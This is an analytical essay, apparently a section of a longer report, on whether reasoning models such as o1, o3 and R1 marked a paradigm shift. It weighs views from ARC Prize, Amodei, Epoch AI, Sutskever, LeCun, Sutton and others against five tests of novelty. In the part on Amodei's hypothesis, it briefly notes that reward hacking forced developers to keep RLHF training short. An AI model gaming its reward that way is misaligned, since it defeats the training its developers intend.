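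The size of the effect also depends on how analysts measure it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

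Much of the case that progress sped up rests on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Epoch's public data show no second break either. Its trend for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, predicted a record score of 165.3 at the start of September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

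If METR is right, the trend from late 2025 onwards is increasingly weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning and test-time compute specifically. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks probably helped make models useful to researchers, but those researchers can then use the models to improve any part of the process, including pretraining.

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to what happens at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. On OpenAI's real internal research tasks, the horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. These data cover only four months at one company, and no comparable data exist from before o1. Without them, nobody can tell whether real research work sped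 up in 2024 about as much as the benchmarks did or much less.

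## How commentators classified the reasoning models

Commentators began to classify the reasoning models within a day of o1-preview's release, long before anyone had estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same gain. Many used the word "paradigm", but some meant what companies use their computing power for, and others meant what it takes to produce intelligence. Several also had a stake in the classification, because they sold these models, ran startups built on a rival approach, or had made public predictions that the new models might disprove.

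### The first verdicts on o1

On 13 September 2024, the day after OpenAI released o1, Alberto Romero announced a "new paradigm of scaling" and a "new paradigm of AI" in his AI newsletter (*OpenAI o1*, 2024). He argued that companies had until then put most of their compute into training, whereas o1 could use more of it to answer a harder question. ChatGPT, he wrote, would use about as much energy to add two and two as to attempt a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

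Romero wrote that OpenAI had applied and improved the chain-of-thought method, which Google had invented two years earlier, and that this felt "like a patch". He thought the new part was that the method could be scaled much further. But he misread OpenAI's training plot as showing the old pretraining paradigm, when it showed compute spent on reinforcement learning. He credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 how to reason, but saw thinking time as the only new thing to scale.

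OpenAI's researchers used similar language soon afterwards in the Sequoia Capital interview. Ilge Akkaya called o1 "fundamentally different from what we're used to with LLMs" and a "paradigm shift", because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to think and the skill carried over to many kinds of reasoning. A few minutes earlier, she had called ChatGPT a paradigm shift because it gave the public a "universal interface" to AI. By that standard, a better way to use an existing kind of model can be a paradigm shift, so her description of o1 does not imply that it contained a new idea about intelligence.

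Noam Brown called test-time compute a "different dimension for scaling" that was "so far pretty untapped". People had worried that AI progress would stall because pretraining was becoming too expensive and text was running short, but he thought a second dimension meant progress could go much further than they expected. He considered the direction of the trend more important than what o1-preview could do. He expected reinforcement learning to have as much impact "in this new paradigm" as GPT-4 had.

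When the interviewers asked what might hold test-time compute back, Brown compared it to the path from GPT-2 to GPT-4, where a simple idea took years of work to scale up. He also said that longer thinking clearly brings diminishing returns. The new paradigm he described was a second thing to scale, and he expected scaling it to involve familiar work.

### A new stage of training

In January 2025, Amodei called reinforcement learning on chains of thought a "powerful new paradigm", and a footnote to his essay refers to "the reasoning paradigm shift" as having already happened. In his scheme of three dynamics, a paradigm shift means only that developers have added a new type of scaling. He wrote that the gains were limited to "certain select, objectively measurable tasks", such as mathematics and coding competitions, and to reasoning that resembles them.

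His forecast also depended on much more than the new stage. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases did not change that estimate because they roughly fit the long-running fall in costs.

Andrej Karpathy, who had doubts shortly before o1, later took a similar view. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025), published on 19 December, put RLVR first in a list of "personally notable and mildly surprising" developments that he called "paradigm changes" (the quotation marks are his). He wrote that the recipe for training a language model had been stable for years until RLVR became "the de facto new major stage" in 2025.

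Twelve days later, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the rest of Karpathy's argument in his year-end review, *2025*. Karpathy wrote that RLVR improved models so much for its price that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". Companies kept their models at about the same size and ran reinforcement learning for much longer, and Karpathy attributed most of the year's progress to this.

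Karpathy's claim is about budgets, so companies' financial records could settle it without agreement on what a paradigm is, but the companies do not publish those figures. By Kourabi and Patel's account, his description fits OpenAI much better than Google, so "most" may be true of only some companies.

Willison called RLVR a "revolution" that o1 had begun and, in the same passage, a "trick". He was slow to see its use because the early demonstrations solved logic puzzles and counted the letters in "strawberry", which he never needed to do. He changed his mind because reasoning models could use tools, which let them plan a task with several steps, run a search or a program, and reason about the result before continuing. He found that AI-assisted search now worked, and that a good reasoning model could trace even very awkward bugs through a large codebase. At the start of 2025 he had predicted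 that AI agents would not happen, and by December he considered himself half wrong.

### ARC Prize's change of verdict

The best-documented change of mind is at ARC Prize, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded to reward progress on his ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet designed them to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks, which he regards as the part of intelligence that language models lacked.

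ARC Prize tested o1-preview as soon as it came out and an early version of o3 that December. The table combines both sets of results. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private puzzles, so that it can detect models fitted only to the public ones.

| Model | Public puzzles solved (%) | Semi-private puzzles solved (%) | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 14 | 0.3 |
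| o1-preview | 21.2 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Early o3, 6 attempts | 82.8 | 75.7 | 1.3 |
| Early o3, 1,024 attempts | 91.5 | 87.5 | 13.8 |

In September 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* described o1 as a paradigm shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", but "not a departure from the broader paradigm of fitting a curve to a distribution". On this view, o1 had learned from many generated chains of thought, so it could reuse familiar patterns of reasoning but would struggle when a problem needed a new one. The scores seemed consistent with this, since o1-preview did only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, and took more than ten times as long.

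ARC Prize also warned against reading too much into a smooth curve of accuracy against test-time compute. Ryan Greenblatt had found the same kind of curve with GPT-4o. He scored 43 percent by having it write 2,048 small programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the example pairs. Even a brute-force search without AI can solve about half of the puzzles. Beating the benchmark that way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and people plainly do not solve puzzles like that. ARC Prize concluded that "we still need new ideas for AGI."

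In December 2024, François Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 was "not merely incremental improvement" but "new territory". He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. In his view, this can make a model very good at familiar tasks, but an unfamiliar task requires assembling a new program from old parts. He thought o3 could do this because it searched through possible chains of thought while working on an ARC-AGI puzzle, and each chain was in effect a program written in English. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute.

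The jump from 18 to 75.7 percent is very large and hard to describe as a continuation of earlier progress, but the argument based on it has several weak points.

Chollet wrote that progress before the reasoning models had been extremely slow, from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. The Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a similar list from Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, in which the score then rises to 21 percent with o1-preview. That step compares GPT-4o's score on the semi-private puzzles with o1-preview's score on the public ones. On the semi-private puzzles alone, the score rose from 5 to 18 percent. Both accounts also leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reached 14 percent without reasoning training, so ordinary language models were improving faster than either account suggests.

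OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. The semi-private puzzles were still new to the model, but they had the same format as the puzzles it had trained on.

The second o3 result is less informative about novelty than the first. ARC Prize reported 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles with 6 attempts each, and 5.7 billion tokens with 1,024 attempts each. The model made more attempts in the second test but used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. About 170 times the compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or roughly 5 points for every tenfold increase. Greenblatt had got 43 percent from GPT-4o with many attempts and an automatic check, so Chollet's remark about giving GPT-4 more compute is more convincing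 for pretraining than for test-time compute.

He was openly speculating about how o3 worked. He guessed that an evaluator model guided the search, perhaps as in AlphaZero, and said that the system relied on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled. A month later, R1-Zero needed neither, though that does not show how OpenAI built o3. R1-Zero has the same network as DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, which makes "architecture is everything" a strange summary. The claim holds up better if "architecture" includes how developers train and run the network.

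Chollet himself also had reservations about cost, though he expected it to fall quickly. o3 cost about $27 per semi-private puzzle with 6 attempts and about $4,560 with 1,024 attempts, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The o3 figures are restated at ARC Prize's current rate of $80 per million tokens. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original price of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, which implies a rate of about $60.

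ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one Chollet had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released model did significantly worse than the early version and scored under 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. Chollet had predicted that the early version might score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2. He had also said that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks.

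ARC Prize also changed its classification of o1. In September 2024 it had placed o1 within the broader paradigm of curve-fitting. In another post that December, it grouped o1 with AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, as an example of "moving beyond pure deep learning".

Classifying o3 as a new kind of system was convenient for Chollet, who had long argued that larger language models would not be enough. If o3 were a language model, its score would count against his view instead of supporting it. But he did not invent the category for o3, since he had previously named program search guided by deep learning as the best route to AGI. He also said that o3 fell short of what he had meant, because its programs were English instructions that it could not run and test directly, and because it could not learn to write them by itself.

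### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei called the reasoning models a new paradigm in January 2025. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said reinforcement learning is "actually just the same" as pretraining.

Patel had asked what the scaling hypothesis was now that companies were scaling reinforcement learning, since the public had no known scaling law for it. Amodei answered that he held the same view as in 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". (He also said that GPT-1 had just come out at the time. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so one of the dates may be slightly off.) The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter very little, and that progress depends on a short list of factors. As he remembered it, there were seven:

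1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range;
4. how long training lasts;
5. an objective that can keep scaling;
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable as the system grows.

Predicting the next token is one objective that fits the fifth item. Another is getting a reward for reaching a goal, whether the reward comes from checking mathematics or code, or from a more subjective source, as in RLHF.

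His two statements are compatible because in 2025 he was describing what companies scale, and in 2026 he was describing what produces intelligence. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was new in the first sense, because companies had spent very little on it. In the second sense, it was an example of something already on his list. Companies may therefore have needed new infrastructure and budgets for it, but not a new theory of what produces intelligence.

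Amodei's evidence was that performance rises in the same way as in pretraining. He said that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests increase with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted is some public evidence for this pattern, but it levels off much sooner than the pretraining curve, so "just the same" describes how predictable the gains are better than it describes how long they last.

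Amodei also expected reinforcement learning to repeat the history of pretraining. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text, mostly fiction, and generalized poorly. Models began to do things nobody had trained them for only with GPT-2, which trained on a broad collection of web pages. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. He thought reinforcement learning would lead to the same kind of generalization, because it had started with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and was spreading to many other tasks. In his view, companies build training environments for office software to add variety to the training, as they once did by collecting web pages, and not to teach models every program individually.

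Toby Ord guessed that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth. Amodei, by contrast, said that Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he again gave no numbers.

The success of reasoning models is only a modest test of the hypothesis, because the list is so broad that almost any method that improves with more compute and data would fit it. However, the hypothesis would have been in doubt if o1 had needed a specially designed reasoning module. Amodei recalled that in those years people worked on reasoning as a separate problem from language models, but by Brown's account, o1 did not need such a module.

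The list covers test-time compute less well, because all seven items, at least as Amodei explained them, are about training. The "raw compute" in the first item could include the compute a model uses to answer, but only on a loose reading.

Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which Amodei considers basically the same hypothesis, fits the reasoning models better. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation, namely learning and search, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Pretraining scaled up learning. A reasoning model that tries an approach, detects a mistake and goes back is doing something like search, even if no separate search program is running. On this view, the reasoning models added the second of Sutton's two methods, and test-time compute was part of the theory from the start.

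### Epoch AI on continuity

Epoch AI's early 2025 essay *The promise of reasoning models* says that reasoning models "should likely be interpreted as continuous with prior innovations". This sentence is about how companies divide their compute between developing models and serving customers, not about the whole dispute over whether reasoning models were a paradigm shift.

Ord had suggested two ways in which that division might change. If companies spent their next hundredfold increase in compute on answering questions, each extra customer would cost more, large developers would lose some of their advantage, and smaller ones might be able to compete. Or companies could use reasoning models to generate training data for better reasoning models, and keep most of their compute for themselves. The essay argues that neither is likely. Developers already had several ways to trade training compute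 against the compute used for answering, such as training a smaller model on more text. Estimates based on those methods suggest that a company should spend roughly similar amounts on the two. The essay extends this pattern to reasoning models, but describes that step as speculative.

The same essay is much less restrained about what the models can do. It calls the success of reinforcement learning on language models a "critical discovery", since learning from human text alone is less likely to take a model past human performance. It gives a probability of about 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI will prove arbitrary theorems better than top mathematicians, given 30 days for each statement. It predicts slower progress on most economically valuable work, such as video editing, where little of the skill is written down and feedback on a single editing decision is slow and expensive. The essay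 says AI still needs breakthroughs in multimodality, autonomy, long-term memory and robotics to automate all valuable work.

So the essay combines a claim of continuity with a bold forecast and a cautious one. Its last paragraph refers to "the next big paradigm shift in inference scaling", which implies that the reasoning models were the previous one.

### Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton

Some commentators who classify reasoning models as part of the existing approach think that approach is nearing its limits. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, about companies looking for alternatives, quotes two of the best known.

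**Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling". The first age began in the year of AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build, which made deep learning the leading approach. He says the scale is now so big that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

o1, o3 and R1 all fall within his age of scaling. If he had thought that the reasoning models ended the old approach, he could have drawn the line in 2024, which is where Amodei puts the arrival of the new type of scaling. Sutskever was describing broad periods, though, and this is an inference from his dates, so it should not carry as much weight as a considered verdict on o1.

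**Yann LeCun**, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left the company in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". The progress of reasoning models tests this claim only if they count as scaled LLMs. If he treats o3 as a language model with something important added, no result from o3 can refute him, because o3 was not made by scaling alone.

LeCun's reasons suggest that he should class reasoning models with the models he rejects. He objects to models that learn by predicting raw data, such as the next word or pixel. Reasoning models begin with that kind of training and still produce their chains of thought one token at a time, so reinforcement learning would not remove his objection. His alternative, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts at that level, so it can ignore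 irrelevant detail. A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. In one test, a robot using a version of JEPA moved objects it had not encountered before. LeCun evidently still held this view in 2026, when he was pursuing the alternative at a new company, AMI Labs.

**Rich Sutton** is a more surprising sceptic, because the bitter lesson and much of reinforcement learning come from him. Patel, who had interviewed him in 2025, paraphrased his objection but warned that the paraphrase might not be exactly Sutton's view. In this paraphrase, something with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. That the models need these environments suggests that they lack that core, and that companies are "scaling the wrong thing".

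On that argument, language models still fall short when reinforcement learning is added. A reasoning model gets this training before release, and its parameters stay fixed afterwards. The training is therefore closer to more schooling than to learning on the job, where a person learns a new program while using it and keeps what they learned.

Transformer's article makes a similar comparison with driving. Its writer qualified for a licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The writer concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and calls the belief that it will a hunch. But machines do need much more experience than people, as Amodei also accepts.

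### The same verdict with opposite forecasts

Amodei in 2026 and Sutskever both put reasoning models in the same era as earlier models, and ARC Prize, in a September 2024 post, placed o1 in a broader existing paradigm. This shared classification doesn't indicate what each expected to happen next. Amodei gave a 90 percent chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and personally expected it much sooner. Sutskever thinks the field has to go back to research, and ARC Prize also wrote that new ideas are necessary.

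The phrase "new paradigm" is no more informative. Brown used it because he thought there was much more room for progress than people believed. Chollet, who was just as impressed by o3, expected it to fail on a new set of easy puzzles.

One disagreement behind the forecasts is about how much experience a system needs. Amodei agrees that models train on trillions of tokens, while people hear or read far fewer words. He calls this "a genuine puzzle" but guesses that it does not matter, because training may correspond partly to the long evolution that prepared the human brain, and because a trained model can learn quickly from its context. According to Patel, Sutton sees the same inefficiency as a sign that the central ingredient is missing. Patel also asked Amodei why companies build so many training environments if models can already learn so well from context. Amodei answered that breadth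 in training produces general ability, which is plausible but assumes the generalization that the sceptics doubt.

The other disagreement is about tasks whose results can't be checked easily. Amodei was nearly certain about programming but had a slight doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Epoch's essay describes hard-to-check tasks as a much larger obstacle, arguing that they make up most valuable work. Evidence on either question would change a forecast more than agreement on what counts as a "paradigm".

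| Who | When | Verdict | Main reason | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero | September 2024 | New paradigm | Models can spend more compute on harder questions | A promising line of research, with easy mistakes remaining |
| ARC Prize | September 2024 | Shift within the same broader paradigm | o1 reuses learned patterns of reasoning | New ideas needed |
| Akkaya, to Sequoia Capital | Autumn 2024 | Paradigm shift | Reinforcement learning teaches the model to think | Hopeful that it extends beyond mathematics |
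| Brown, to Sequoia Capital | Autumn 2024 | New paradigm | A second dimension to scale | A higher ceiling than people expected |
| Chollet, for ARC Prize | December 2024 | New territory | o3 assembles new programs while it works | Not AGI; further progress needs new ideas |
| Amodei | January 2025 | New paradigm | A new type of scaling joins pretraining | AI smarter than almost all humans, most likely in 2026–2027 |
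| Epoch AI | Early 2025 | Continuous with earlier innovations | Similar trade-offs did not change how companies divide compute | Superhuman mathematics soon, most other work later |
| Sutskever, quoted by Transformer | Around 2025 | Part of the age of scaling (inferred from his dates) | The scale is already very large | Back to research |
| LeCun, quoted by Transformer | 2025 | Probably the same approach (inferred from his reasons) | Predicting raw data is the wrong way to learn | Will not reach human level by scaling alone |
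| Sutton, paraphrased by Patel | 2025 | The same missing ingredient | Models need too much data and too many special environments | Companies are scaling the wrong thing |
| Karpathy | December 2025 | "Paradigm change" | RLVR became a major new stage and took compute from pretraining | No forecast attached |
| Willison | December 2025 | Revolution, and also a trick | Reasoning lets models use tools well | Useful agents for code and search already exist |
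| Amodei, to Patel | February 2026 | Just the same as pretraining | Both fit the Big Blob of Compute hypothesis | 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years |

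## Whether a new axis counts as a fundamental novelty

People who disagree about the reasoning models often accept the same facts and apply different tests of novelty to them. Most of the arguments use one of five tests:

1. *Principle*: building it taught people a new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano's prosaic AGI is AGI that fails this test.
2. *Algorithm*: it needed a learning or search procedure that nobody had invented before.
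3. *Quantity*: it gave developers a new scaling axis, in the strict sense of range, predictability and independence.
4. *Surprise*: informed forecasters had not expected it.
5. *Reach*: it gave models abilities that no feasible spending on the older axes would have produced.

The table applies them to RLVR, to test-time compute and, for comparison, to the growth of pretraining from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

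| Test | Pretraining at scale | RLVR | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Arguably. Predicting text gave models many skills nobody had trained them for, though researchers can't fully explain why. | Probably not. Learning from reward is decades old, even if few people expected models to pick up self-checking so easily. | No. Game programs already searched before they moved. |
| Algorithm | Partly. The transformer dates from 2017, but next-word prediction is older. | No, judging by R1, whose GRPO simplifies PPO. OpenAI has not published o1's method. | No. Voting, learned verifiers and written reasoning all came before o1. |
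| Quantity | Yes. The loss followed a power law over eight factors of ten in compute. | Mostly. The curves are regular, but the best public ones cover about two factors of ten, and gains depend on the base model. | On some tasks. Extra compute helps a lot in mathematics and cybersecurity and hardly at all in medical conversations. |
| Surprise | Yes, for most people. Amodei told Patel that even he thought it was "50/50" in 2019. | Partly. Aschenbrenner described something close to it three months before o1, but Karpathy still had doubts five weeks before. | Less so. Brown had been looking for a general version since July 2023. |
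| Reach | Probably. No affordable set of labelled examples would have covered so many tasks. | Unsettled. The early gains were worth roughly ten times more pretraining, which some companies could afford. | Partly. A larger model can replace some thinking time, but not all of it. |

The last cell reflects the roughly fixed amount of calculation the network does for each token. A model that has to answer immediately can't do a calculation that needs more successive steps than its layers allow. More pretraining might help it memorize the answer or find a shortcut, but some problems allow neither. This limit is one reason written reasoning matters, but models could already write out steps before o1.

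RLVR and test-time compute look like weaker versions of pretraining in most rows of the table. They differ from it only in degree on principle and surprise, the rows someone could cite for calling GPT-3 a revolution and o1 routine. Pretraining does not clearly pass the tests of principle and algorithm either. If only those two tests count, AI may have had no fundamental novelty during the period in which it became famous.

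### The case for novelty

The argument that a new axis is fundamental has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What developers can scale determines what they can build.
2. Pretraining had limits, and the new axes relax them.
3. Forecasts based on pretraining alone went wrong.
4. Therefore, opening an axis is a fundamental change, whatever the age of the algorithm.

Premise 1 leaves out efficiency. Amodei guessed that compute multipliers come to about 4x a year, or 64x over three years. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from the early reasoning models was about 10x. On those figures, three years of ordinary engineering produced a larger gain than the first year of the new axes. A defender can reply that efficiency runs into the same obstacles as spending. More efficient training does not create more text, and without more text, making a model larger eventually stops helping. So the premise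 holds best when an old axis is nearly exhausted.

Pretraining may not have been nearly exhausted, which is a problem for premise 2. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* mentions projections that developers will probably use up the available human-written data by the end of the decade. That limit was still some years away when o1 came out, and in early 2026 Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still bringing gains. RLVR has a limit too, since it needs problems with checkable answers that the model sometimes gets right.

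The usual reply is that developers compare prices rather than wait for an axis to stop working, and in late 2024 another million dollars went much further on reinforcement learning. That is true, but it replaces the premise that a new axis relaxes a limit with the premise that it costs less, and a compute multiplier also makes results cost less. The point about text still holds. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, so a shortage of web pages does not stop it from training further.

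Premise 3 is hard to assess because few people published forecasts that explicitly assumed pretraining would remain the only axis. A mechanical extrapolation would have done badly, because two years after o1-preview the trend for reasoning models was about 20 points above Epoch's old trend line. But Amodei told Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. This is weak evidence, because it is his own recollection and he runs a company that benefits from a reputation for foresight. Still, the public forecasts on Metaculus also barely moved.

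A supporter of the argument might say that these forecasters did well because they assumed developers would find something else to scale, and Amodei's 2017 list did include a reinforcement learning objective. If that explanation is right, the forecasts depended on developers finding a new axis, which supports the claim that axes are important. But then the new axes did not surprise the people who had thought about them most, so the explanation that helps the argument on the test of quantity also weakens it on the test of surprise.

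Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that anything that changes what companies can build is fundamental. A sharp fall in chip prices would change what they can build, but it would not be a new idea about intelligence.

The best answer to this objection is the precedent of deep learning. In *Deep Learning* (2018), a critical review of the field, Marcus writes that the general idea behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, training networks with several layers, was not new, and that deep learning became practical partly because of more compute and data. Jensen, Danks and colleagues nevertheless call the change a paradigm shift and trace the present wave of AI to it in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium. If an old method could start a paradigm in 2012 because it finally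 worked, perhaps reinforcement learning on language models could do the same in 2024. But deep learning displaced most earlier image-recognition methods, whereas the reasoning models still begin with pretraining. The precedent is therefore a better reason to call the reasoning models important than to call them a replacement.

### The case against novelty

The opposing argument has the same structure:

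1. A fundamental novelty requires a new principle of intelligence.
2. The components of the reasoning models were known.
3. Their success confirmed an existing hypothesis, that general methods improve with scale.
4. Therefore, the change was prosaic.

Premise 1 may exclude too much. *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (srconstantin, 2017) gives examples of what should count as a breakthrough in machine learning. The major ones are neural networks (1957) and backpropagation, the method for calculating how each parameter contributed to an error (first dated to 1986, then corrected to 1974). The minor ones are network designs such as LSTMs (1997), convolutional networks (1998) and neural Turing machines (2016). If only the major advances count as fundamental, there had been none for decades when the essay appeared, even though AlexNet and AlphaGo were already out. That standard treats AlexNet, AlphaGo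 and GPT-4 as equally unoriginal, so it is not much help in predicting what AI will do in three years.

It may still be the right standard for Christiano's purpose. He wanted to know whether researchers could usefully work on alignment before anyone had built an AGI. If AGI will involve no new principle, researchers already know roughly what kind of system they have to align, and it doesn't matter much whether the last improvement came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. People who forecast AGI or invest in chips have other reasons for asking about novelty.

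The objection to premise 2 is that familiar parts can produce an unfamiliar result. In early 2024, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether long reinforcement learning runs on a language model would remain stable, or whether rewarding only the final answer would teach the model to correct itself. But these were known unknowns, in Christiano's terms.

That reply works only if the questions are specific. "Can a computer learn to reason?" is also a known unknown, and people asked it in the 1950s. If it counted, every future discovery about reasoning would be prosaic. A fairer rule would count only questions that name a method someone could try without inventing anything else. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues came close to meeting this rule when they suggested studying the link between STaR and reinforcement learning.

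Premise 3 has the most serious problem because the hypothesis is so broad. Amodei's list of what matters includes an objective that "can scale to the moon", but gives no way to recognise one before trying it. Steady gains from an objective therefore support the hypothesis, while a lack of gains can be explained by saying it was the wrong kind of objective. For example, Amodei mentioned RLHF to Patel as one of the rewards that fit the list, yet reward hacking had forced developers to keep RLHF training short. That could count against the hypothesis, or it could just mean that RLHF used a poor version of the objective. Amodei also said that he had not "seen very much that is not in line with" the hypothesis, but this is weaker evidence if hardly any result could contradict it.

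The hypothesis does imply that a general method with more compute will usually beat a clever, specialized one. R1 could have needed the tree search and step-by-step rewards that DeepSeek tried and dropped. It did not, so the hypothesis gained some support, though much less than if it had specified how much reinforcement learning would help.

The conclusion is reasonable for anyone who accepts premise 1. But people can easily mistake "prosaic" for "minor". Christiano invented the category to describe AGI, so a prosaic development could still be one of the largest changes in human history.

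### Three thought experiments

A machine-learning researcher in 2016 who read the DeepSeek report on R1 would probably not find the learning rule surprising. REINFORCE was already 24 years old, and AlphaGo had just shown what a network could do if it first imitated people and then learned from winning. The researcher would have to learn what a transformer is, but could do so from a few pages.

The base model would be much harder to believe, because it has only learned to predict text and already solves about one AIME problem in six. For example, srconstantin argued in a February 2017 essay that people would probably need to understand how concepts work, at the level of an algorithm, before they could train a system to learn them. srconstantin also doubted that a robot learning to navigate a room by reinforcement learning would work out for itself that objects fall when dropped. A reader with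 these views would be surprised mainly by pretraining.

The answer changes if the researcher sees the recipe but not the results and has to guess how much reinforcement learning will raise the score. Many would probably guess too low, because one right-or-wrong signal for thousands of tokens seems like very little to learn from. The size of the effect would surprise them even though the method would look ordinary, so RLVR ranks low on the tests of principle and algorithm and somewhat higher on surprise.

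Suppose that OpenAI and DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024, and that accuracy had risen by a few points and then stalled. Believers in the scaling hypothesis could have said that the base models were too weak, that the reward was not scalable, or that numerical errors had spoiled the run. None of these explanations would have been absurd, since numerical precision alone made a large difference in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. Sceptics would have taken the failure as proof that language models lack something essential.

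How much the actual success supports the hypothesis depends on whether its believers would have accepted a failure as evidence against it. Take a reader who gives the hypothesis a 50 percent chance. With invented figures, say it implies an 80 percent chance that RLVR works, while the rival views imply 40 percent. Then

after success: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67 percent

after failure: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25 percent

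But if the hypothesis makes failure as likely as the rival views do, it also implies only a 40 percent chance of success. The reader's confidence in it should then stay at 50 percent whatever happens. People who would have explained away the opposite result can't claim the reasoning models as confirmation.

This experiment is also evidence against treating RLVR as more of the same. In 2023, few informed people doubted that ten times more pretraining would lower the loss, because they could extrapolate from a known scaling curve. They had no such curve for reinforcement learning on language models, and a careful person could have expected it to fail. A company takes a very different risk when it pays to find out whether a new curve exists than when it pays to move along a known one.

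Suppose pretraining alone could match a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, but only with a million times the compute used to pretrain V3-Base. That pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so matching the reasoning model would take about 3.3 × 10³⁰. This is 33,000 times as much as a run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that the largest runs had passed by the time of Epoch's 2025 analysis. If training compute grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶, it would reach 3.3 × 10³⁰ in about seven and a half years.

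Text would be a worse obstacle. Under the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found, using a million times the compute requires a model a thousand times larger and a thousand times as much text, or nearly 15 quadrillion tokens. If the projections reported by Live Science are even roughly right, nobody could collect that much. In this scenario, the claim that pretraining could have done it "in principle" would be correct, but no developer could have acted on it. The test of reach should therefore specify a date and a budget, because otherwise its result will change every few years.

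The figure of a million is hypothetical. Epoch's central estimate of a 10x gain for the early reasoning models equals only about twenty months of growth at fourfold a year. Reasoning models would pass the test of reach more clearly if that gain kept growing as developers spent more on the new axes.

### How a definition can protect a claim

Suppose that in 2022 an optimist and a pessimist argue about whether the current paradigm will lead to AGI. In 2035 a company builds AGI by combining pretraining, RLVR and long chains of thought with a new method that lets the model's parameters keep changing as it works. The optimist says that scaled-up language models led to AGI. The pessimist says that language models were not enough, because they needed at least two additions. Neither could have lost the argument, because they never agreed on which additions would count as a new paradigm.

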